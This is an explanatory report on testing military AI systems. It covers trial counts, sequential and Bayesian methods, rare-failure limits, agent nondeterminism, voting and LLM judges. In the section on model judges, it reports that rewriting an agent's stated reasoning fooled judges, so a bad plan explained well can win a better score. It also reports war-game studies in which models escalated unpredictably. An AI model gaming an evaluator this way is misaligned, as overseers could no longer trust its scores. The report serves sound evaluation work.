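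A company can also get an inflated score without any retest if it tries 20 equally good versions of a model and submits the one that scores best. Some of that score is luck, so the model will probably score lower on a fresh test. The army needs to know how many versions and attempts there were, as well as the result of the last attempt.

A retest is reasonable when engineers have found and fixed a real fault, since the repaired system is a new test article. But testers may look for excuses only after failures. If a loose cable is blamed for a failure but was also loose during successful trials, it can't explain the failure. Testers can guard against this bias by deciding beforehand what makes a trial invalid and applying that rule equally to successes and failures.

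Testers can also count every trial. Suppose the recogniser fails on its tenth trial, nobody changes it, and it then succeeds 29 times. The full record is one failure in 39 trials, which is too few to demonstrate 90% reliability, because a plan that allows one failure needs 46. If an army wants to allow up to five attempts, it can decide this in advance and require more trials in each. With 44 trials per attempt instead of 29, all of which must succeed, a 90% reliable system has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing at least one of the five.

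### Stopping when the answer is clear

Fixing the number of trials in advance can waste some of them. If a recogniser misses eight of its first ten tanks, the other 90 planned passes are unnecessary. In sequential testing, testers check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 2* describes contractors using such tests to meet the reliability requirements in military specifications.

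One common version compares two possible reliabilities, such as 99% and 90%. A success is 1.1 times as probable if the system is 99% reliable as if it is 90% reliable (0.99 ÷ 0.90), and a failure is one-tenth as probable (0.01 ÷ 0.10). Testers start at 1 and multiply by 1.1 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure. They accept the system when the product reaches 19 and reject it when the product falls to 1/19. These limits keep the risk of accepting a 90% reliable system and the risk of rejecting a 99% reliable one at around 5% each.

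In this example, the system is accepted after 31 successes in a row. One failure raises the number of successes needed to 56, and two failures in the first 19 trials lead to rejection. On average, the test takes about 40 trials for a 99% reliable system and about 24 for a 90% reliable one. A fixed plan that keeps both risks below 5% takes 61 trials and allows two failures. If a system's reliability is between 90% and 99%, at around 96%, the product can stay between the limits for a long time, so testers usually set a maximum number of trials.

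Stopping early saves trials only if each trial is scored before the next one, which is easy for a recogniser running on labelled video but hard when analysts need a week to study each flight. It can also leave some conditions untested. If the first 31 passes all take place in clear weather, the test will end before anyone has flown in fog. Testers can mix the conditions from the start or require a minimum number of trials in each.

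Sequential testing differs from retesting until success because testers set both stopping limits before the first trial, and those limits account for the repeated checks. If an official watches a fixed-length test and stops it when the results look good, nothing corrects for the repeated checks.

### Using earlier evidence

Suppose an army puts 100 recognisers through the 29-trial plan. Twenty are 99% reliable and 80 are 89% reliable, just below the 90% requirement. About 15 of the 99% reliable recognisers will pass, along with about three of the 89% reliable ones. Roughly one in six of the accepted recognisers therefore falls short of the requirement, although each one demonstrated 90% reliability with 95% confidence. If most of the 100 had been 99% reliable, the share of accepted recognisers that fall short would have been much smaller. Testers need some belief about a system's reliability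 before the test to say how probable it is that the system meets its requirement.

Bayesian statistics includes that belief in the calculation. Testers express what they know beforehand as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each range of reliability. They combine it with the test results to get a posterior distribution, which lets them make statements such as "there is a 95% probability that the true rate is above 90%". In *Bayesian Methods in Test and Evaluation*, a guide from an Air Force centre that advises on test statistics, Sieck and Kolsti (2022) argue that decision makers find such statements easier to understand than confidence intervals.

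If testers begin by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the method changes little. They need 28 trials without failure to reach a 95% probability that reliability is at least 90%, against 29 in the ordinary plan. The saving comes from earlier evidence. Suppose the recogniser succeeded in 48 of 50 developmental trials. Testers might ignore these results, count each one as half a trial, or count them fully:

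| Weight given to the 50 earlier trials | Operational trials needed, with no failures | Chance of passing if the system is only 80% reliable with soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.2% |
| Half | 20 | 1.2% |
| Full | 10 | 10.7% |

Giving the company's trials full weight lets the army run 18 fewer operational trials. This is worthwhile if company engineers flying over a controlled range get the same results as soldiers facing dust and jamming. If they don't, full weight makes the army about fifty times as likely to accept a system that works only 80% of the time when soldiers use it.

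The dispute over Bayesian testing is mostly about whether that condition holds. Supporters argue that ignoring relevant data wastes money, especially when each trial uses up a missile. *Improving Reliability Estimates*, from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that supports the Pentagon, notes that nearly every published reliability analysis of a major weapon uses only the last phase of testing. Analysts usually do this because the last phase examined the most representative version of the system. That is a good reason to give earlier results less weight, but not to discard them all.

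The Stryker armoured vehicle became a common example in this debate. Wilson, a statistician at North Carolina State University, and colleagues combined data from its developmental and operational tests using both Bayesian and conventional methods. Combining test phases therefore does not require Bayesian statistics, but it always requires an assumption about how the phases are related. A National Academies panel also studied how prior knowledge could help testers choose the conditions and sample sizes for the Stryker's operational test. Using prior knowledge this way is less controversial because a wrong guess about where the vehicle will struggle makes the test inefficient but does not count as evidence that the vehicle works.

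*Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), accepts shorter tests based on earlier data. It tells analysts to weight those data by relevance and to avoid a prior so strong that operational results can hardly change the estimate. Suppose the developer had 480 successes in 500 trials and analysts gave them full weight. If soldiers then succeeded in only 15 of 20 trials, the combined estimate would still be 95%. Analysts would be nearly certain that the system exceeded 90%, even though it failed in a quarter of the soldiers' trials. They should take such a conflict as a sign that the earlier trials measured something different.

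In December 2024, the department replaced the guidebook series containing that advice with a manual, but it still wants to use earlier data. Its manual for AI directs operational testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center has been developing Bayesian methods and training materials for combining data from contractor, developmental, live-fire and operational tests, to help field systems sooner.

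Stopping early is also disputed. Sieck and Kolsti argue that testers can treat interim results as final as soon as they have learned enough. Suppose testers with no earlier evidence check after every trial and stop when the posterior probability reaches 95%. A system that is exactly 90% reliable then has about a 10% chance of acceptance within 60 trials, roughly twice its chance with a single check at the end. A strict Bayesian would reply that the posterior is still correct if the prior is. But an army that buys many systems still has reason to care about the acceptance rate, because its priors will sometimes be wrong. It can calculate that rate in advance and raise the threshold for stopping.

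Sieck and Kolsti recommend two safeguards that both sides can accept. Everyone represented on the test team should agree to the prior before seeing any test data, and analysts should repeat the calculation with a prior that contains little information. If the two calculations lead to different decisions, the new trials have not settled the matter, and the army must either run more trials or openly rely on the old evidence.

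### Failures too rare to count

Trials work well for finding out whether a recogniser misses one tank in ten, but they are much less useful for showing that a catastrophic error is rare enough. Suppose an armed drone must not mistakenly attack friendly troops more than once in 100,000 flights. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need about 300,000 flights without such an attack to show this. At 50 flights a day, that would take more than 16 years, and after a single attack 300,000 flights would no longer be enough.

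The classic analysis of this problem concerns ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the program, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Makers of civil aircraft often have to meet a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure, about 114,000 years, before expecting even a 50% chance that it would run another billion without one.

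The limit is more reasonable than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets it still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying. They add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the advanced technology needed to protect a crew from the enemy makes it harder to use simple designs, which are safer from faults.

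Fixing the faults found in testing improves reliability more and more slowly, because the common faults appear first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new and worse fault, and only another long run without failure can show that it did not.

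Prior evidence helps less than one might hope. If a development method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11/12, or about 92%. That is far below the confidence needed for a one-in-a-billion claim. Littlewood and Strigini prefer Bayesian methods to conventional ones, but find that both usually give answers within a factor of ten of each other. The answers differ more when the observer already believes strongly that the system is safe, but then the test has contributed very little to the conclusion.

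Kalra and Paddock applied similar arithmetic to cars in 2016. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one could be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

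A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion among safety engineers, accepted the arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. This is a fair point about learning from cars that customers already drive, but it does not help an authority that has to decide before release. An army will rarely have 100,000 copies of a new weapon to test in peacetime.

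*Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) uses real crash data and reaches a more optimistic result. It calculates that fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China need only millions of miles to meet a "Vision Zero" criterion for fatal crashes with 95% confidence, while a fleet in Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare, needs 1.9 billion. These distances depend heavily on the criterion. A fleet exactly as deadly as American drivers would complete five million miles without a death about 95% of the time, so that record could not meet Kalra and Paddock's standard.

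Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 review of their argument, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledges that cheap simulation allows far more trials than were possible 20 years earlier. But the doubt then shifts to the simulator and to the program that scores the results. Suppose a drone completes three million simulated flights without attacking friendly troops. The formula would put the rate of such attacks below one in a million. But a 2% chance that the scoring program cannot recognise such an attack would matter far more than the one-in-a-million figure, and another three million simulated flights would not reduce it.

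Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that others have read into their work, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. A simple device can support a stronger claim than a complex one. If a mechanical lock physically prevents a warhead from arming within a kilometre of its launch point, engineers can inspect and test the lock separately, and the launch crew's safety no longer depends on a neural network's error rate. Testers would still need trials to measure how often the weapon endangers people farther away.

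### How many alarms are real

So far, every trial has had the same probability of success. But a recogniser can make two kinds of error, and a test needs enough trials to measure each. Passes over tanks measure recall, the share of real tanks that the recogniser reports. Passes over other objects measure specificity, the share of those objects that it does not report as tanks. The army cannot learn from a thousand passes over tanks how often the recogniser will mistake a tractor for one.

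Suppose recall and specificity are both 95%, and the drone looks at 10,000 objects, of which one in 100 is a tank:

| | Recogniser reports a tank | Recogniser reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other object | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The recogniser is right about 9,500 of the 10,000 objects, an accuracy of 95%. But only 95 of its 590 alarms are real, so its precision is about 16%. An artillery unit that fired at every alarm would be firing at something other than a tank five times out of six. If *π* is the share of objects that are tanks, then

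precision = (recall × *π*) ÷ [recall × *π* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *π*)]

The same recogniser has a precision of 95% on a test range where half the objects are tanks. Its precision falls to 16% when the drone moves to a valley where tanks are rare, although the recogniser works as well as before. Under the Department of Defense manual, each programme decides whether to add its own measures to the standard ones. Specificity is worth adding because a commander can use it with recall to recalculate precision for the place where the unit will operate. This assumes that the other objects there are no harder to tell from tanks than those on the range.

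The recogniser would need a specificity of about 99.9% to raise precision to 90% in that valley while keeping recall at 95%. To demonstrate that specificity with 95% confidence, testers would need 2,995 passes over objects that are not tanks, without one false alarm. A test with 50 tanks and 50 trucks has far too few trucks to do this.

A second sensor can help with fewer drawbacks. Suppose the drone checks each alarm with a heat camera and a separate recogniser, also with 95% recall and specificity. If the recognisers' mistakes are independent, about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 25 of the 495 false ones will remain, so precision rises to about 78% while recall falls to about 90%. But that independence is doubtful. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because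 some inputs were hard for all of them. Similarly, a decoy with a heater inside could fool both cameras. Testers therefore have to measure the two recognisers together on the same objects, including decoys, before multiplying their error rates.

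## What if the same system answers the same task differently each time?

A tank recogniser will nearly always give the same picture the same label. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and an agent that uses such a model varies even more. An army that asks an agent ten times to plan the same supply convoy could get ten different plans, eight good and two that send the trucks over a bridge too weak to hold them. If testers run each task only once, they can't tell whether the agent always fails on certain convoys or occasionally fails on all of them.

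### Where the variation comes from

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score at each step. Software converts the scores into probabilities and then usually picks the next token at random according to them. Suppose "north" has a probability of 55% and "south" 40% in a sentence about a convoy's route. Two runs with identical instructions will pick different words about half the time. The chosen word becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer, so one run goes on to plan a northern route and the other a southern one.

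Testers can set the temperature, which controls how random this choice is, to zero. The software then always picks the most probable token, but the answers still vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the remaining variation to rounding. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total would round to 101. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a difference in the last digit can change which one the software picks.

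An agent also depends on things outside the model. A database may have changed since the last run, a web page may fail to load, or the agent may start with different notes in its memory. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the random numbers controls none of this. Testers can record the database's replies and replay them, so that the agent gets the same list of available trucks in every run. This shows how much of the variation comes from the model alone, although in service the agent will face variation from both the model and its surroundings.

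Small differences matter because each step of an agent's work builds on the earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents repairing software faults on 500 tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In one run it then searched a single file and made a repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole folder and made a repair that worked. For one model, setting the temperature to zero delayed the split but did not prevent it, moving the median point at which two runs diverged from the 5th token at its usual temperature to the 56th.

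An army that runs a model on its own computers can also control the arithmetic, which makes the agent much more repeatable. That helps engineers reproduce a fault, but it doesn't make the agent reliable. A repeatable agent that plans a bad route will plan it every time, and a staff officer who words the request slightly differently may still get a different plan. Removing randomness can also reduce performance. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20% at temperature zero, while another did about equally well at both.

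### Counting successes when runs differ

Suppose the agent produces a usable plan for a particular convoy with probability *p*, and its runs are independent. Testers can report three different figures:

- the average success rate, or pass@1, which is *p*
- pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, which is *p*^*k*

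With five attempts, the figures are far apart:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in five (pass@5) | Five successes in five (pass^5) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95.1% |

For a set of tasks, testers calculate each figure for every task and then average the results. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4%. It solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five (its pass^5). A better agent, with an average success rate of 63.5%, still had a pass^5 of only 49.1%.

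Pass@*k* is useful when someone can tell which attempt succeeded and the failed ones do little harm. A programmer can ask for five repairs, run the software's own tests on each, and keep one that passes. But a convoy commander may learn that a route was bad only when the trucks are ambushed. Pass@*k* is therefore the wrong measure for a military task with no second chance. A company that advertises "99.97% within five attempts" may be selling an agent that fails one attempt in five.

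The average success rate is enough for a commander who will use the agent once, but a unit that must repeat the same task without a failure, such as running the same convoy on five consecutive nights, needs pass^*k*. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, the unit has about a one-in-three chance of getting five good plans.

Milletarì and Kundu show that raising an agent's observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^*k* on average when there are only a few runs, because a lucky sample raises the result by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. The unbiased method finds the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, the first method gives an estimate of 33% (0.8^5) for pass^5. The ten runs contain 252 groups of five, and 56 of them have no failure, so the unbiased estimate is 22%.

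### More tasks or more repeats?

A test team that can afford 1,000 trials might give the agent 1,000 different convoys once each, or 50 convoys 20 times each. Both tests estimate the same average success rate, but not equally well. The measured average can be off because the agent was lucky in its runs, or because the team happened to choose easy tasks. Milletarì and Kundu's formula, published in November 2026, separates these two causes:

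variance of the measured average = (*τ*² + mean within-task variance) ÷ *M*

*M* is the number of tasks. *τ*² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, so it is zero if every task is equally hard for the agent. The within-task variance measures how much one task's result varies by chance. It is *ρ*(1 − *ρ*) ÷ *N* for a task with a true success rate of *ρ* and *N* runs, and the formula uses the average of this variance over all tasks. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

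Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of all convoys and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its true average is 90%. Every convoy's success rate is 10 points from that average, so the between-task variance *τ*² is 0.1², or 0.01. The within-task variance for a single run is zero on the convoys where the agent always succeeds and 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, on the others. The mean across all convoys is therefore 0.08, which is divided by the number of runs per convoy when results are averaged over several runs.

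With 50 tasks and 20 runs each, the variance is (0.01 + 0.004) ÷ 50, which gives a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks and one run each, it is (0.01 + 0.08) ÷ 1,000, which gives about 0.95 points:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | 1.4 points |
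| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

However many times testers repeat the same 50 convoys, a standard error of at least 1.4 points remains, because repeats add no information about convoys outside the test. Testers who treated the 20 runs of each convoy as 20 separate tasks would report a standard error of 0.95 points when the real one is 1.7. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulated example, with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the same mistake reduced the reported standard error from 7.3 points to 2.5.

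The formula assumes that the testers drew the tasks independently from a larger population. If the unit will drive only those 50 convoys, the *τ*² term disappears, and 20 runs of each give a standard error of about 0.9 points. An army that defends a few known routes may be close to this case, but an expeditionary force is not.

### What only repeats can show

If the goal is to estimate the average, new tasks are a better use of trials than repeats. But the 1,000 single runs would produce about 900 successes and 100 failures, and testers couldn't tell the roughly 400 successes on convoys where the agent is unstable from the 500 on convoys where it never fails. In the other test, the agent would fail about four times in 20 runs on a convoy where its success rate is 80%, and would have only a 1% chance of not failing, so testers could identify nearly all the unstable convoys.

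The average also does not determine pass^5. In this example, pass^5 is the mean of 100% and 32.8%, or about 66%. If every convoy had a 90% success rate, pass^5 would be 59%. If the agent always succeeded on nine in ten convoys and always failed on the rest, pass^5 would be 90%. All three agents have the same average, so a test with one run per task would not distinguish them. The unit would probably prefer the last agent, because it could learn which convoys to plan by hand.

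These figures apply when an agent repeats one task. A unit that plans five different convoys, chosen at random, has a 59% chance of getting five good plans from any of the three agents, because only the average success rate matters when each task is new. Testers therefore need to know whether the mission repeats the same task or keeps changing it.

An AI system's overall score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran the same model five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 in overall scores on a 100-point scale. But the agent passed only 15 of the 32 test cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, compared three runs of an expense claim. Two models had the same best score of 0.80, but one of them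 could not reproduce it. A third model scored 0.10 in every run, which made it the most consistent but useless for the job, so a measure of consistency means little without a success rate.

A team with a fixed budget could run most tasks once to estimate the average success rate, then repeat the tasks where failure would do the most harm. Five runs of a task are a weak check, since a system that succeeds on a particular convoy task 80% of the time has a 33% chance of passing all five. Even after 20 successes in 20 runs, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that the system's success rate on that task is above about 86%.

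### What recent tests of consistency have found

The broadest measurements come from civilian tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times each, with the temperature set to zero where the model allowed it. For each task, the team calculated (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The result is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

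Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but an overall reliability score that also covers robustness and self-assessed confidence improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none in research tasks. Many models also did worse when a task was reworded without changing its meaning, though they coped well with deliberately introduced technical faults. The consistency figures are rough and somewhat too high because they rest on only five runs. A task that a model has an even chance of passing on each run would average 0.2 on this scale instead of 0.

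In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined how agents' behavior varies between runs. Six models attempted 19 office tasks ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The ten simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same request, so all the variation came from the models. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The inputs they gave those tools varied more, with a similarity of 0.69. The final texts matched exactly less than 5% of the time, so testers who compare wording will nearly always find differences.

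When an agent's choice of tools was consistent across runs, it was right in 90% of runs, compared with 61% when the choice varied. Variation in what the agents typed was not significantly linked to success. That finding may not carry over to military tasks. Searching an address book for "Alice" or "alice" gives the same result, but one wrong digit in a grid reference can send a convoy to the wrong valley. Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the splits between runs came in the first two steps and suggests monitoring only those. However, most of the tasks needed just two or three steps, so there were few later steps in which runs could split.

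Consistency also matters when comparing products. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated the same 500-task test with each agent, the gap between an agent's highest and lowest scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent. They calculate that detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs of the whole test for each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36. If an army chooses between two suppliers based on a two-point difference in a single run, that difference may be due to chance.

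There are fewer military tests of this kind, but war-game experiments with earlier models had already suggested a problem. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which five models played eight nations through a simulated 14-day crisis and escalated suddenly and unpredictably. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gave models 20 versions of one crisis prompt that differed only in wording, and their decisions changed. Researchers began to measure consistency because of these experiments, but the results are poor evidence about current models.

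*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest recent test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied the country and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, at a temperature of 1 and with the options in a new random order each time. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

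All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Of the nuclear answers from DeepSeek's model, 78% came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear answers, so an officer who asked it once might have received a nuclear recommendation that it would not have repeated if asked again. The changing order of the options probably explains little of this variation, since the models chose each position in the list roughly equally often.

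The test has no correct answers, so it measures only agreement. Google's model was the most consistent in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often, though in under 2% of its answers. A multiple-choice question is also far simpler than staff work, in which an officer can ask follow-up questions. The results still show that testers need several runs before they can say what a model tends to recommend.

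In command and control, inconsistent answers can make it harder for people to work together. The Department of War launched its Agent Network programme in June 2026, in which agents will scan intelligence and offer commanders options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes two staffs who give the same problem to the same planning system and get different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. Each plan may be sound by itself, but the staffs no longer have the same understanding of what comes next, and one plan may take longer to arrive. The paper recommends running the same task many times with the same model version, settings, tools and starting memory to establish how much variation is normal.

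Some of that variation may be harmless or even useful. It does no harm if an agent plans different routes for the same convoy and all of them are good. It can also help protect convoys, because an enemy with a copy of a perfectly repeatable agent could predict their routes. Testers should therefore measure separately how often the plans succeed and how much they differ.

### Would several copies be safer than one?

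If one run is unreliable, an army might run several copies of the model and take a vote. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the question is whether a bridge can carry the trucks, and each copy is right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of five copies would be right 94% of the time. But a success rate of 80% across many bridges usually means that some bridges are easy for the model and others hard. On a bridge where each copy is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right 16% of the time.

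Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this with 15 fairly small models and 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They split each error into a part that all copies of a model share on a given question and a part that varies between copies. The shared part made up about 91% of the variation in error. If *r* is that share, then *n* copies are worth

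*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. For 30 copies, this comes to 1.1. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

Letting the copies debate their answers did not help much either. After three rounds, the answers within a team were 93% less spread out, but the shared error was unchanged. Agreement among 30 copies adds almost nothing to the first copy's estimate, though an officer might take it as confirmation. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that the answer is unstable.

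More accurate models still have this problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models work out what their teammates wanted or knew in cooperative games and tasks. The error rate was 32% for a weaker model and 11% for a stronger one. The chance that three copies were all wrong fell only from 16% to 9%, but if the errors had been independent, it would have been 0.15% for the stronger model. When one copy of the stronger model was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five.

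Shared errors are not always worse than independent ones, as Beaumaster and Schrater show with two judgements that are each wrong 20% of the time. Suppose two copies check a road for mines, and the convoy is lost only if both miss them. The convoy would be lost 4% of the time if their errors were independent and 20% if they were fully shared. If instead each copy plans half the journey, and a mistake in either half ruins it, independent errors would ruin 36% of journeys and fully shared errors only 20%.

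Using different models helps somewhat. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, 30 answers from different models would be worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no mixed team beat the most accurate single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

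### When another model does the scoring

Scoring repeated runs by hand takes a lot of time. If an officer needs half an hour to judge a convoy plan, 1,000 plans take 500 hours. Testers can check some requirements automatically, such as whether the trucks have enough fuel. To judge the rest, many now give another language model written instructions on what makes a plan good.

A judge makes its own errors, and more runs do not remove them. Suppose 70% of an agent's plans are good, and the judge accepts 95% of the good plans and 40% of the bad ones. It will report a success rate of 78.5%, however many plans it reads. Testers can correct the figure if officers score a random sample, which shows how often the judge accepts good and bad plans:

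true rate = (reported rate − share of bad plans accepted) ÷ (share of good plans accepted − share of bad plans accepted)

Here that is (0.785 − 0.40) ÷ (0.95 − 0.40), or 70%. The correction holds only while the judge's error rates stay the same, so a new agent that makes different mistakes needs a new sample. A judge from the same company as the agent is particularly risky because the two may be wrong about the same things, and the judge would then accept the errors testers are looking for.

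The judge can also vary between runs. If an agent's plans are always good but the judge rejects 5% of them at random, the measured pass^5 will be 77% instead of 100%. Testers can detect this by having the judge score the same recorded plan several times. In the *AgentLens* tests, about 60% of the variation in the overall score came from whether the agent finished the task. Formal checks determined whether it had finished, so an inconsistent judge was not the main cause of the variation.

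Richard and colleagues review the evidence on judges that read the full record of an agent's steps. Some come close to human scorers on software tasks. But in the first comparison with expert scores, no judge did well on every type of task, and judges changed their verdicts when testers reworded the scoring instructions without changing the meaning. In another experiment, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but not its actions, and the rate of wrongly accepted runs rose by up to 90%. An agent could therefore get a better score by explaining a bad plan well. Richard and colleagues conclude that judges suit exploration and sorting better than certification.

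A test team can follow that advice by having officers read the plans the judge flags as doubtful and a random sample of those it accepts. Two or more officers should score some of the same plans independently, because officers will not always agree on what makes a plan good.

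## Who has access to the system and its test data at each stage?

A developer that has seen the test pictures can train a recogniser that does well on them but badly on others, and testers who have not seen the training pictures may never notice. A score's value as evidence therefore depends partly on who could see the test data, run the system or change it before and during the trials.

More than one company may be involved. The recogniser's developer probably trained its own model, but the developer of a planning tool for staff officers is more likely to rent a language model from a vendor such as OpenAI or Google, and may know little more about that model than the army does.

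### From development to full service

The table shows an arrangement that keeps the evidence independent. The rules on datasets and testers' access come from the Department of Defense manual. The rest follows mostly from the need to keep the system unchanged during testing, and programmes differ in the details.

| Stage | Developer | Government developmental testers | Independent operational testers | Users | Outside model vendor |
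|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Sees all data except the independent test dataset; runs and changes the system | See the developer's data; run early versions | See the developer's data; start building the independent test dataset | Try prototypes | Supplies the model and announces changes |
| Developmental testing | Fixes faults, which creates new versions | Run the tests and see every failure | Observe and collect data they may reuse | Take part in some trials | Changes the model only between tests |
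| Operational testing | Cannot see the independent test dataset or change the system | Hand over their results | Run the tests and control the independent test dataset | Operate the system as they would in the field | Cannot see the test questions or change the model |
| Limited fielding | Receives fault reports and prepares updates | Test the updates | Compare field results with test results | Operate the system within stated limits | Offers updates for government approval |
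| Full service | As in limited fielding | Test the updates | Add to the independent test dataset and retest when needed | Operate the system and change permitted settings | As in limited fielding |

Access is broad at first because everyone benefits from finding faults early. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for giving operational testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Before they plan any flights, the testers can see which conditions the developer neglected.

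The developer loses most of its access when operational testing begins. US law bars a contractor's employees from helping to run the operational test of a major weapon, unless the military plans for them to operate, maintain or support it in combat. For example, a company technician who will repair drones at the front may repair them during the test, but an engineer who will stay at the factory may not advise the soldiers on which alarms to ignore.

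The manual requires test plans to state whether a model trains during test events, because some systems change without anyone modifying them. If the recogniser learns from Monday's video, Tuesday's passes over the same tanks test a changed model on vehicles it has already seen.

Users can change a system too. For example, soldiers may be able to adjust how confident the recogniser must be before it reports a tank. At a lower threshold, it finds more tanks but raises more false alarms, so the recall and precision that testers measured at the factory setting no longer apply. The test team has to try the settings that soldiers are likely to choose, or the programme has to lock the control.

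During limited fielding, the drone starts collecting pictures of real enemy vehicles in real conditions. The developer wants these for training, and the testers want them for the independent test dataset. Someone has to divide them before the developer gets any, because a picture can't be used for independent testing once the model has trained on it.

### Four kinds of dataset

If the recogniser's developer has 100,000 labelled pictures, it might put 80,000 of them in the training dataset, from which the model learns. The Department of Defense manual forbids using this dataset to evaluate operational performance.

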